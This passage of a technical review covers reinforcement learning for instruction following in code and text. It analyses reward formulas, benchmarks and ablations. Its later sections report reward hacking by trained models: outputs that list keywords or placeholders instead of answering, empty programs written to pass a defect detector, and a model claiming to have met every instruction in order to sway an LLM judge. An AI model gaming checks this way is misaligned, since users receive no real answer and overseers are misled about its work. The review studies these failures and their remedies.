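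The same rubric lists pairs of constraints as contradictory, but some are compatible. One pair requires importing `math` and forbids `math.pow`, although the library has many other functions. Another requires camelCase variable names and forbids intermediate variables, but code without variables doesn't break a naming rule. Programs could pass the checkers for either pair, so requiring a witness wouldn't exclude these pairs. The human reviewers seem to object that the constraints are pointless together, which is reasonable but doesn't make them contradictory.

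### AutoIF's approach to the wording

Dong and colleagues paid more attention to whether an instruction's wording agrees with its checker. In AutoIF, their system for ordinary text, the model that writes an instruction also writes several checkers and test cases, and the system runs every checker on every test case. It keeps only the checkers that give the expected result on more than half of the test cases, and only the test cases that more than half of the checkers get right. A model then translates each surviving checker back into an instruction, without relying on the original wording. A second model compares this instruction with the original, and the system drops the original if the two contradict each other.

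Each AutoIF instruction begins with a single constraint, so the main risk of conflict is with the user's request. For example, a two-word limit doesn't suit a request for a news article. AutoIF has a language model score how well each request, instruction and response fit together, from 1 to 10, and discards anything below 8. This can remove mismatches like the two-word article, which a program would accept, but it depends on the model's judgment.

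The filters had a modest effect in AutoIF's own experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data fully satisfied 46.6% of IFEval's prompts under loose scoring. This score fell by 1.6 points without the comparison of checkers with test cases, by 0.8 without the back-translation, and by 2.2 without any of the filters. A drop of 0.8 points is only about four of IFEval's 541 prompts, so the value of back-translation in particular is uncertain.

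AutoIF's tests are also not very strict, since a checker can be wrong on almost half of the test cases and still be kept. If one model writes both the checker and the test cases, it can make the same mistake in each. The tests would still be a useful addition to IFCodeEvolve's mutation step, where a new checker can enter the library based on two programs written by the same model. Back-translation would also be easy to add, and running it after the final rephrasing could catch constraints whose meaning has changed.

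## Training on the checkers' verdicts (April 2026)

Each IFCodeEvolve problem comes with functional tests and several checkers, and GRPO needs a single number for each answer. Huang and colleagues combine the verdicts with this formula:

$$r = f + d + 2fd$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the code passes the functional tests and 0 if it doesn't, and $d$ is the share of constraints that the code meets. They compared it with a gated version, in which code that fails the tests earns nothing:

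$$r_{\text{gated}} = f\,(1 + d + 2\cdot[d = 1])$$

The bracket is 1 if the code meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. For a group of four answers, the two formulas give these rewards and advantages:

| Answer | $f$ | $d$ | Reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Gated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, meets every constraint | 1 | 1 | 4 | +1.46 | 4 | +1.61 |
| Works, meets half | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +0.37 | 1.5 | +0.08 |
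| Fails, meets every constraint | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.73 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Fails, meets half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.10 | 0 | −0.84 |

(Some implementations use a slightly larger standard deviation, dividing by one less than the group size, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, do in their worked examples. That would shrink all of these advantages by 13%.)

Under the ungated formula, working code earns $1 + 3d$ and failing code earns $d$, so working code never earns less than failing code. But the two can tie, because failing code that meets every constraint earns 1, as does working code that meets none. A user would nearly always prefer the working code, but a group containing only these two kinds of answer gives GRPO no signal to favor it.

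Meeting a constraint adds three times as much reward to working code as to failing code, but the difference only matters when a group contains both. If all eight answers fail, their rewards equal their values of $d$, and GRPO rescales them to the same advantages that eight working answers with the same values of $d$ would get. The model therefore learns as much about constraints when all eight answers fail as when all eight work.

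The formula can also reward a model for giving up a lot of correctness to gain compliance. Suppose a model's code works 90% of the time and meets half the constraints, for an expected reward of 2.3. If the model could meet every constraint by writing more contorted code, its expected reward would rise as long as that code worked more than 43% of the time. Under the gated formula, the threshold drops to 34% because the bonus for perfect compliance is so large.

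### Why the gated reward did worst

Huang and colleagues found that the gated reward performed worst, which they attribute to sparse rewards early in training. When code fails the tests, its reward is the same no matter how many constraints it met. In the table, the two failing answers get the same advantage even though one of them met all the user's constraints on form. If all eight answers in a group fail, the model learns nothing from them.

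How often that happens depends on how unevenly the failures are spread across problems. The two models in this experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Seed-Coder-8B, start out passing the functional tests on roughly 60% to 70% of similar problems. If every attempt at every problem had a 60% chance of success, fewer than one group in a thousand would consist entirely of failures. If the models always solved 60% of the problems and never solved the rest, 40% of groups would. Nobody has reported the actual share, but it is presumably somewhere in between, so the explanation is plausible.

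The evidence for the ranking is also limited to training curves of reward and entropy, which measures how varied the model's answers are. If each reward curve uses that run's own formula, the gated run would look worse even if both runs produced identical answers. For example, the four answers in the table average 2.0 under the ungated formula and 1.4 under the gated one. Benchmark scores for models trained with each formula would settle the ranking.

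A third version was meant to reward constraints only when the code meets all of them. As printed, it replaces the $d$ in the middle of the ungated formula with $[d = 1]$ but keeps the product $2fd$, so working code still gets partial credit.

The result appears to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found gating useful. They trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Without a gate, the model learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, and its accuracy dropped at first. Adding a gate, which gave the length reward only for correct answers, prevented most of that drop. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%. Accuracy fell slightly on three of the other four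 test sets and stayed the same on the fourth.

So gating weakened the learning of the secondary requirement in both cases. Liu and colleagues wanted correctness to come first and accepted the weaker learning, whereas Huang and colleagues mainly wanted to teach the constraints. The constraints are also much harder to satisfy than a length limit, so the model is less likely to master them right away and neglect the task.

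Ma, Zhang and colleagues encountered the same sparsity with a stricter check in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026). They reward a model when a program verifier accepts its code, which proves that the code meets a formal specification on all inputs. A more detailed reward outperformed a pass-or-fail one under otherwise identical settings.

### The runs and their results

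All training used GRPO with eight answers per problem, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Huang and colleagues left out the penalty that Tülu 3 had used for drifting from the starting model. The runs were small by current standards, using a single server with eight GPUs. If the batch size counts problems, a pass over all 4,241 of them takes about 17 steps.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Seed-Coder-8B each went through the three rounds of generating problems and training on them. Three other models, with 1.3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the finished set of problems that Seed-Coder-8B had helped to select. These are the prompt-level pass rates on the Python parts of two public benchmarks:

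| Model | IFEvalCode, before | IFEvalCode, after | CodeIF, before | CodeIF, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 24% | 43% | 8% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% | 61% | 7% | 30% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 47% | 61% | 15% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42% | 66% | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 58% | 71% | 25% | 41% |

Every model improved a lot after training. The trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed constraints better than the untrained 32-billion-parameter one on both benchmarks. Problems selected with an 8-billion-parameter model were also useful for training a model four times as large.

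Most of the improvement came in the first round. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached 59% on IFEvalCode after that round, and the other two rounds added less than three points. Seed-Coder-8B went from 47% to 56%, then 60%, then 61%.

### Does the code still work?

The table above counts only constraints. IFEvalCode also has functional tests, since Yang and colleagues designed it to score correctness separately, and Huang and colleagues report how often an answer passes the tests *and* meets every constraint:

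| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15.2% | 22.3% | 25.2% | 25.7% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 29.0% | 29.5% | 32.9% | 31.4% |

These gains are much smaller. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's compliance rose by 33 percentage points, but its rate of working, compliant code rose by only 10. Nearly all the published IFEvalCode scores are multiples of 1/210, which suggests a test set of 210 problems. If so, Seed-Coder-8B went from 61 fully successful answers to 66, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

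Huang and colleagues attribute Seed-Coder-8B's small gain to a strong starting point that left little room to improve. This explanation is unconvincing because the model was still failing on 71% of the problems.

If both tables use the same verdicts on the constraints, subtracting one from the other gives the share of answers that met every constraint but didn't work. This share rose from 13% to 36% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 18% to 30% for Seed-Coder-8B. The additional answers may be ones that were already broken and now have the right form, or ones that used to work and broke as the model tried to satisfy more constraints. The reward would encourage either change. Distinguishing the two requires the functional pass rate before and after training, which Huang and colleagues don't report.

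For a user, the joint rate is the most informative of these numbers, and it makes the training look useful but not transformative.

### Parity with proprietary models

The abstract says that the 32-billion-parameter model reached parity with the best proprietary models. The published scores support this on only one of the benchmarks, and only for some of the models:

| Model | IFEvalCode | CodeIF |
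|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 80% | 56% |
| Seed-1.8-thinking | 79% | 36% |
| Seed-1.6-thinking | 72% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trained | 71% | 41% |

On IFEvalCode, the trained model scores below all six comparison models. On CodeIF, it beats four of them but trails Claude 4.5 Opus by 14 points and GPT-5.2 by 25. These scores measure only constraint following, and there is no joint rate for the trained 32-billion-parameter model. A fairer summary is that training brought an older open model into the range of the weaker proprietary models at following constraints.

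Some of the competing models' CodeIF scores may also be too low. Seed-1.8-thinking met every constraint on 36% of tasks but only 68% of constraints on average, which means it met about half the constraints on the tasks where it missed any. The trained Qwen model met about 81% on such tasks. Since Seed-1.8-thinking met every constraint on many tasks but only about half on the rest, some of its answers were probably cut off or misread, though the published figures don't show which.

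### A different judge but similar constraints

The scores on both benchmarks come from an LLM judge, which Huang and colleagues don't name. It is prompted to analyze each constraint briefly and then list "Yes" and "No" verdicts. The training reward was computed differently, which makes the results more convincing. If the models had only learned the checkers' quirks, such as the variable checker's acceptance of `best: int`, their scores from the judge would probably not have risen so much.

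The judge may be lenient, however. It passed Gemini 3 Pro on 83% of the Python problems in IFEvalCode, while the benchmark's own check functions passed the same model on 64% in the Inspect Evals run. That run covered only about 25 Python problems, so part of the gap could be sampling error. A lenient judge would raise scores both before and after training, so the gains could still be real.

The constraints are less independent. Huang and colleagues took the idea of constraints with slots from CodeIF. In a comparison by hand, 16 of the 27 original training templates have a close counterpart among the 50 that Yan and colleagues list for CodeIF. CodeIF's "Your code should define a variable named {variable_name}" matches one of the training templates almost word for word. Both sets also cover banned loops, `switch` statements, required data structures, naming conventions, initial values and forbidden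 functions.

Huang and colleagues checked for contamination and found no sequence of 13 words or word pieces shared between the training data and either benchmark, and 2% to 6% overlap for sequences of five. This is good evidence that the models hadn't seen the test problems, but they could still have seen the templates, many of which are shorter than 13 words.

The results therefore show that what a model learns about these kinds of constraint carries over to new programming tasks and to a different judge. They don't show much about whether it carries over to new kinds of constraint, which is where models trained on IFEval's 25 types of instruction had trouble. A simple test would be to train without one of the five categories, such as libraries, and then measure compliance with constraints in that category.

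### Which parts of the system helped

Huang and colleagues removed the main components of IFCodeEvolve one at a time. These are the prompt-level rates for Seed-Coder-8B:

| Version | IFEvalCode | CodeIF |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 15.2% |
| Full system | 61.0% | 33.3% |
| Schemas chosen at random, without tree search | 59.1% | 29.0% |
| All problems generated in one round with a fixed actor | 58.7% | 29.0% |
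| Fixed schema library | 61.4% | 28.7% |

Each component seems to add about four points on CodeIF and almost nothing on IFEvalCode. CodeIF has 348 Python tasks, so four points is about 15 tasks, and it isn't clear that a second training run would give the same differences. Most of the improvement remains when the schemas are chosen at random. Having a few thousand solvable problems with accurate checkers probably matters most.

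The Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rows of the same table conflict with the main results, where the final model scores 84.4% at the instruction level and 30.1% at the prompt level on CodeIF. The ablation table lists 82.7% and 26.7% for the full system, and the main results' numbers for the version with a fixed actor. Taken literally, the ablation table shows that removing any of the three components improved the model's CodeIF scores.

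The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped two rows. Even with the swap undone, the version with a fixed schema library would beat the full system at the prompt level, 31.3% to 30.1%. The full system and the fixed-actor version also have identical IFEvalCode scores to four decimal places, which a swap wouldn't explain. The Qwen rows are best ignored until Huang and colleagues correct them.

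The model that generates the problems had a larger effect than any of these components. Replacing Seed-1.6 with Qwen2.5-72B as the generator lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 61% to 49% on IFEvalCode and from 30% to 17% on CodeIF. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did as well as Seed-1.6, so other groups can use the method without a proprietary model. These results fit the limitation that a generator can only produce problems it can solve itself.

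There is no comparison here between training on the verdicts and using a checker for each constraint to pick the best of several answers from an untrained model. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies on improving the quality of model-written code and compared 66 techniques with this kind of sampling, giving each the same amount of computation. Only one of the 66 clearly beat sampling on the quality it was meant to improve, which is about what chance would produce. Training has an advantage when no checker is available, because the trained model needs only the prompt, but for constraints that already have checkers, sampling is the baseline that training should beat.

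### IFCodeBench

Huang and colleagues built the benchmark IFCodeBench from their generated problems. Seed-1.6 screened the candidates before people reviewed them. In the rubric's example of a valuable problem, the constraints change the solution from filling in a two-dimensional table to computing a single product with `reduce`.

The scores imply that 144 of the 530 problems have one to three constraints, 261 have four to six, and 125 have seven or more. Here are the scores of some of the 19 models tested, using the checkers for the constraints:

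| Model | Tests, 1–3 | Tests, 4–6 | Tests, 7+ | All constraints, 1–3 | All constraints, 4–6 | All constraints, 7+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 97% | 87% | 97% | 91% | 77% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 94% | 90% | 82% | 94% | 87% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | 84% | 77% | 97% | 92% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 87% | 74% | 94% | 85% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 86% | 82% | 76% | 65% | 60% | 37% |
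| Seed-Coder-8B | 73% | 63% | 59% | 47% | 37% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69% | 67% | 58% | 26% | 14% | 2% |

The prompt-level rate falls steeply as the list gets longer, but the individual constraints don't get harder. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B met 50% of them on the shortest lists and 64% on the longest. This may be because IFCodeEvolve stops adding constraints once the actor has trouble, so short lists often contain a difficult one.

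Functional success also falls between the shortest and longest constraint lists, by 9 points for GPT-5.2 and 15 for Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison isn't controlled, because the tasks differ between the groups. Tasks got long lists only if the actor kept succeeding, so those tasks were probably easier to begin with, and the constraints may lower functional success by more than these drops suggest. Testing the models on the same tasks without constraints, as SWE-IF does, would measure the effect directly.

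The table of results also doesn't give the share of problems on which a model both passed the tests and met every constraint. GPT-5.2 passed the tests on 87% of the problems with long lists and met every constraint on 77%, so it did both on between 64% and 77%. The table has no scores for the trained models either, although this is the only benchmark where Huang and colleagues had both functional tests and syntax-tree checkers. They may have left those scores out because the benchmark comes from the same pool of generated problems as the training data.

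### How closely the checkers and the judge agree

On the problems with seven or more constraints, the checkers' and the LLM judge's prompt-level rates differ by about two points for a typical model but by 15 for Seed-OSS-36B (64% and 79%).

That gap amounts to 19 of 125 problems, and it moves Seed-OSS-36B from ninth of 19 by the checkers to second by the judge, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. On shorter lists, the judge also scored it 4 to 6 points higher than the checkers did.

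Some of its answers may not have parsed, perhaps because of stray text around the code, but this could explain only part of the 15-point gap. A checker would fail every constraint in such an answer, while a judge could ignore the stray text. At the instruction level, the two methods differ by 8 points (88% and 97%), so at most about 8% or 9% of the answers could have failed completely, which would account for little more than half of the gap. The rest must come from individual constraints on which the two methods disagree, and somebody would have to read those answers to find out which method is right.

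GPT-OSS-20B shows the opposite pattern. On the longest lists, it met 83% of the constraints according to the checkers and 72% according to the judge, yet the prompt-level rates are only four points apart. The judge seems to have marked most constraints as failed in certain answers that would have missed at least one anyway. If it did the same on CodeIF, that would help explain the odd scores of Seed-1.8-thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B met only 59% of constraints on CodeIF but 90% or more on IFCodeBench according to the checkers.

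### Other runs that reward the form of code

Published training runs that reward constraints stated in a coding prompt still seem to be rare. Several others use related rewards.

*CVeDRL* (2026) trained models to write unit tests, using GRPO with one reward based on running the tests and another based on rules checked on the syntax tree. One rule requires the code to contain a class based on Python's `unittest` framework. Such rules are the same for every prompt, so the model can learn one format instead of working out what is required from each user's request.

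Ouyang, Qian and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), because they also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Seed-Coder-8B with GRPO. One of their rewards came from static analysis of general code quality and another from running tests. Training Seed-Coder-8B on the static reward alone slightly raised its functional scores, from 84.8% to 85.4% on the HumanEval exercises and from 85.2% to 86.8% on MBPP. The same training improved Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on MBPP but lowered it on HumanEval, from 88.4% to 85.4%.

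These changes are small, so rewarding the form of code doesn't necessarily make it work less well. But IFCodeEvolve's constraints often exclude the natural solution to a problem, which general quality rules rarely do.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried introducing the rewards in stages, beginning with the output format and adding the tests only once the model did well enough on the earlier rewards. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this gave better results on most benchmarks than summing all the rewards from the start. Staging would be worth trying with constraints, since it avoids both the groups that give no training signal under the gated reward and rewarding broken code throughout training.

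For general prompts, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines executable checks with scores for overall quality and for a list of criteria. Adding the checks improved results modestly overall and more on the PreciseIF benchmark. With the checks, the reward also more reliably ranked responses that met more of the checkable constraints above those that met fewer. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such checks are better evidence of failure than of success, because an answer that breaks a necessary constraint is invalid, but one that meets them all may still be wrong. By that argument, Huang and colleagues' formula is doubtful where it gives a reward of 1 to compliant code that fails the tests.

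Laboratories' own reports put more emphasis on whether code works. In its technical report on Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen (2026) describes creating about 800,000 software engineering tasks by putting bugs into existing projects. Each bug has to make existing tests fail, and undoing it has to make them pass again. These tests check whether the model has fixed the bug, but not whether the fix has the form a user asked for. The report also mentions mixing a small amount of instruction-following data into an earlier stage of training. ByteDance's Seed team worked on IFCodeEvolve with researchers at Yale, but their paper doesn't state whether ByteDance trains its own models on checkers' verdicts.

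## What models learn when they are optimised against checkers (2025 to 2026)

Training on a checker's verdicts makes a model better at passing the checker. The model may learn to follow instructions better, but it may also learn to raise its reward without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary text, because researchers have trained models on text constraints since Tülu 3 in 2024.

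### Constraints that weren't in the training

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, by Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, introduced the benchmark IFBench to test how much of models' high scores on IFEval came from practice on its 25 types of instruction. IFBench combines real users' requests with 58 new types of constraint, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on its 300 prompts, although models with only 2 billion parameters score above 80% on IFEval.

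The IFBench paper adds another 29 constraint types for training, combines them with IFEval's 25, and uses GRPO to train models on them. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. (The paper's introduction gives 45.9% for the last figure, but its tables assign that score to a different model.) None of IFBench's 58 constraint types appeared in training, so the gain there suggests that what a model learns from checkers can carry over to new constraints.

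Variety in the training constraints seems to matter a lot. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with three, even though the test prompts have at most three. For numeric constraints, training on values that didn't overlap with the test values lowered scores, while a range wider than the test range worked as well as the test range or better. IFCodeEvolve's code templates also have slots for numbers, so a wide range is probably a good choice there too.

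Pyatkin and colleagues also left out one category of constraint at a time from training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores the most, while leaving out letter case or format made almost no difference. Models apparently learn some of these skills from practising other constraints but need direct practice for the rest. Nobody has reported the same experiment for IFCodeEvolve.

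A comparison with preference training on the same prompts is less encouraging. GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval and preference training scored 79.7%, but on IFBench they scored 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts. Nearly all of GRPO's advantage in this experiment was therefore on familiar types of constraint.

### Passing without answering

The same training made the answers worse in other ways. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges which of two answers to an ordinary request is better, the Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge dropped by only one or two points, so it kept most of its abilities but used them less when it answered.

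In one published example, the user posed a word problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and asked for a response of at least 972 words with certain keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The trained model replied by repeating the keywords in bold and did not attempt the problem.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a reward model. A response that met at least one constraint gained a point if the reward model scored it well and lost half a point if not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30%, so the model kept only about a quarter of its gain on new constraints. They call the loss in instruction following slight, which is hard to accept for IFBench. The two runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of answers per prompt, so the reward model may not have caused all of the loss.

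Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the problem more systematically. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning, and the same Tülu model. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated each response from 1 to 10 on how well it answered the request. Averaged over these five settings, training on checkers alone raised the share of IFBench prompts with every constraint met from 26.98% to 44.93%. The quality rating fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

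The judge sees the request without the constraints, so some of the drop in rated quality comes from the constraints themselves. For example, if a user wants an answer without repeated words, a good response may look odd to a judge that isn't shown that constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training, and the constraints can't explain that drop.

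Released models show similar behaviour. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question, and its answer was rated 9.33. When they added that the response must contain exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4. This response passed the checker but was rated 2.00. Among the leading models they tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to give lower-quality answers. In the open OLMo 3 family, all three models trained with reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers than their predecessors, though that training also covered other tasks.

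This makes it harder to interpret progress on IFBench. By June 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* was 83.3%, from Grok 4.3. Artificial Analysis reports only whether responses satisfy the constraints, so models may have achieved some of the improvement since 2025 by sacrificing answer quality.

### What the checkers leave out

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ a response, then

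$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x) \cdot p(c \mid y, x)$$

The rule is written with ∝ ("is proportional to") because it omits division by the probability of the constraints given the request, which is the same for every response. The factor $p(c \mid y, x)$ is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which is either 1 or 0 with a deterministic checker. The factor $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the response given the request alone. Applying the rule therefore means discarding the responses that break a constraint from those the model would naturally give, and keeping the rest in their original proportions.

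A reward based only on checkers measures $p(c \mid y, x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$, so it gives the list of bold keywords the same reward as a solution to the flower problem that contains them.

Yoon and colleagues measure the missing factor with the frozen model from before training. They give it the request without the constraints and compute the average log-probability it assigns to the response's tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, this average fell from −1.50 to −5.91 during training on checkers. That corresponds to a drop in typical token probability from 22% to 0.3%, so the trained model was writing very unlikely answers to the request.

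Adding a bonus for likely responses, the obvious remedy, failed because repetition is the easiest way to produce likely text. Responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the quality rating fell to 1.91, lower than with no bonus.

CALIF, their own method, rewards responses only within a band of likelihoods. Before training, the frozen model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The average log-probabilities of these responses, both computed given the request alone, are the lower limit $\ell_0$ and the upper limit $\ell_1$. If $r$ is the share of constraints that a new response meets and $\ell$ is its own average log-probability, the reward is

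$$r_{\text{CALIF}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + \alpha \text{ (if } r > 0\text{)} & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.1. Suppose the limits are −1.9 and −1.2. A useful response at −1.5 that meets every constraint earns 1.1, a list of keywords at −5 earns 1, and a repeated phrase at −0.4 earns nothing. (If the limits come out in the wrong order, responses above $\ell_1$ still earn nothing and the rest keep $r$.)

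With a bonus of 0.1, a keyword list that meets both of two constraints still earns more than a good answer that meets one. But the bonus has its full effect once the model can pass the checkers, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If all eight responses meet every constraint and four of them are in the band, the rewards are 1.1 and 1, and the advantages are +1 and −1. This rescaling may be why values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality.

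The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each limit does:

| Reward | All constraints met | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checkers and a likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
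| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Across all five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64%, with a quality rating of 4.59, slightly above that of the untrained models. The gain in constraint satisfaction was a little less than half the gain from training on checkers alone. Some of the missing gain probably wasn't worth having, because a response that ignores the request isn't much use even if it satisfies a constraint such as containing exactly five numbers.

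A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model is a simpler way to protect quality, but it did much worse. With a penalty large enough to keep Qwen3-1.7B's quality at 3.98, constraint satisfaction reached only 23.0%.

The gains also extend beyond IFBench. Yoon and colleagues tested the models on three other benchmarks, which cover style and content as well as form. CALIF beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on checkers alone did so in only 14. These results are better evidence than the quality rating because they don't depend on judging an answer without its constraints.

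### Adding a judge

Another way to supply the missing information is to have a language model judge whether the response does what the user wanted. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a blog title inside double angle brackets. A model can pass a check for the brackets by returning the placeholder `<<title>>`. The system adds an intent check, in which the judge identifies the purpose of the instruction and decides whether the response fulfils it. The response earns a reward only if it passes this check and all the others.

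Guo and colleagues also wrote trap instructions to detect hacking. A program searches the responses for known tricks, such as copied placeholders, lists of dummy entries, and one character repeated to reach a required length. The intent check reduced the share of traps on which the program detected hacking from 14.53% to 7.60%. The real rate of hacking could be higher, because the program finds only known tricks. They keep these results out of the reward, since a model trained on them could learn to avoid the listed tricks and use others.

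Their training raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 72.6% to 83.7% and left its average on twelve general benchmarks at about 67.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, divide the constraints between programs and a judge. Programs check length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B judges everything else. The researchers tested this division by asking each method to pick the better of two responses. When the worse response broke a constraint on length, format or keywords, programs picked correctly 61% of the time and QwQ-32B 32%. For style and content, programs managed 13% and QwQ-32B 48%. (Scores below 50% are possible here presumably because a tie counts as a mistake.)

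The reward was the average of the two verdicts. Training raised an early version of Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval. Its AlpacaEval score also rose, from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas the score of the Tülu model in the IFBench work fell from 33.5 to 21.3, so the two ended up in nearly the same place. The judge may have prevented a drop in quality, or the early version's score may have been too low at the start to fall much.

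In *VerIF*'s ablations, removing either half of the reward lowered the model's IFEval score, to 74.7% without the judge and 76.2% without the programs. The judge's benefit is surprising because it assesses style and content, while IFEval is scored by programs. One possible reason is that either verdict alone gives a reward with two values, while the average of both has three. With the average, GRPO would have fewer groups of equal scores, which provide no training signal.

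Models can also learn to exploit judges. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick on a judge's verdicts about whether its responses met a list of criteria. Early in the experiments, the model began adding claims that its responses followed every instruction, and the judge gave these responses higher scores. A program that counts words would not raise a response's score for praising itself.

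He and colleagues responded by training the judge on human verdicts, which raised its F1 agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every prompt, one penalising artefacts such as self-evaluation and the other penalising responses that break off before the end. They write that this fully solved the problem, but they support the claim with examples rather than rates. On their benchmark, the share of prompts with every criterion met rose from 51.4% to 58.1%.

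In the same experiments, a reward for meeting every criterion did better than a reward for the fraction met, which reached 53.6%. Huang and colleagues had good reasons for partial credit in IFCodeEvolve, but their models started out meeting every constraint on far fewer problems. Once a model often meets all of them, an all-or-nothing reward still gives different scores within a group, and it doesn't pay for leaving one constraint out. (A mixture of the two rewards has a printed average of 55.7%, but its three category scores average 52.8%.)

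### Static analysis as a reward for code

In code, the closest equivalent to these experiments is training on static analysis of general quality, which applies the same rules to every program, whatever the user asked for. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes REAL, a system that combines a defect detector with functional tests. The detector returns 1 if it finds no defects and 0 otherwise, and the reward is a weighted average of this score and the share of tests passed. Code that doesn't run gets −1.

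When the detector was first tried without tests, on a security benchmark, the model learned to write empty programs or programs containing only comments. Like the keyword list, these satisfy the checker without doing the task, since a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities.

Their later ablations are more informative because they include numbers. On one set of 519 test problems, the detector uses the type checker MyPy to look for missing type annotations, unreachable code and similar issues, which makes it resemble a fixed list of constraints. "Works" means that the code passes all the tests, and "clean" means that the detector finds nothing:

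| Model size and reward | Works | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, no training | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.5 billion, tests only | 25% | 17% | 8% |
| 0.5 billion, detector only | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| 0.5 billion, both | 31% | 96% | 29% |
| 7 billion, no training | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| 7 billion, tests only | 67% | 15% | 12% |
| 7 billion, detector only | 56% | 94% | 54% |
| 7 billion, both | 67% | 92% | 62% |

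Training on the detector alone ruined the small model's code but lowered the larger one's functional success by only three points. The larger model could probably add annotations to working programs easily, so training gave it less incentive to stop writing real programs. A reward that encourages hacking doesn't always produce it, and a model that can already do what the reward is supposed to measure may do that instead.

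Training on tests alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's functional success on 85 database tasks from 65% to 87%, but the number of programs without a detected vulnerability fell from 75 to 5. Inserting the user's input directly into a query may be an easy way to get the right result on ordinary inputs, and nothing in the tests discouraged it.

Other researchers build similar safeguards into their rewards. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) penalises findings from the security linter Bandit, so working code with serious findings earns less than working code without them. Ouyang and colleagues compare five kinds of reward: whether there is any code to extract, whether it parses, how similar it is to a reference solution, what the linter Pylint finds in it, and how many tests it passes. They run Pylint only on code that parses, and suggest that the first reward can check whether the extracted code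 is empty.

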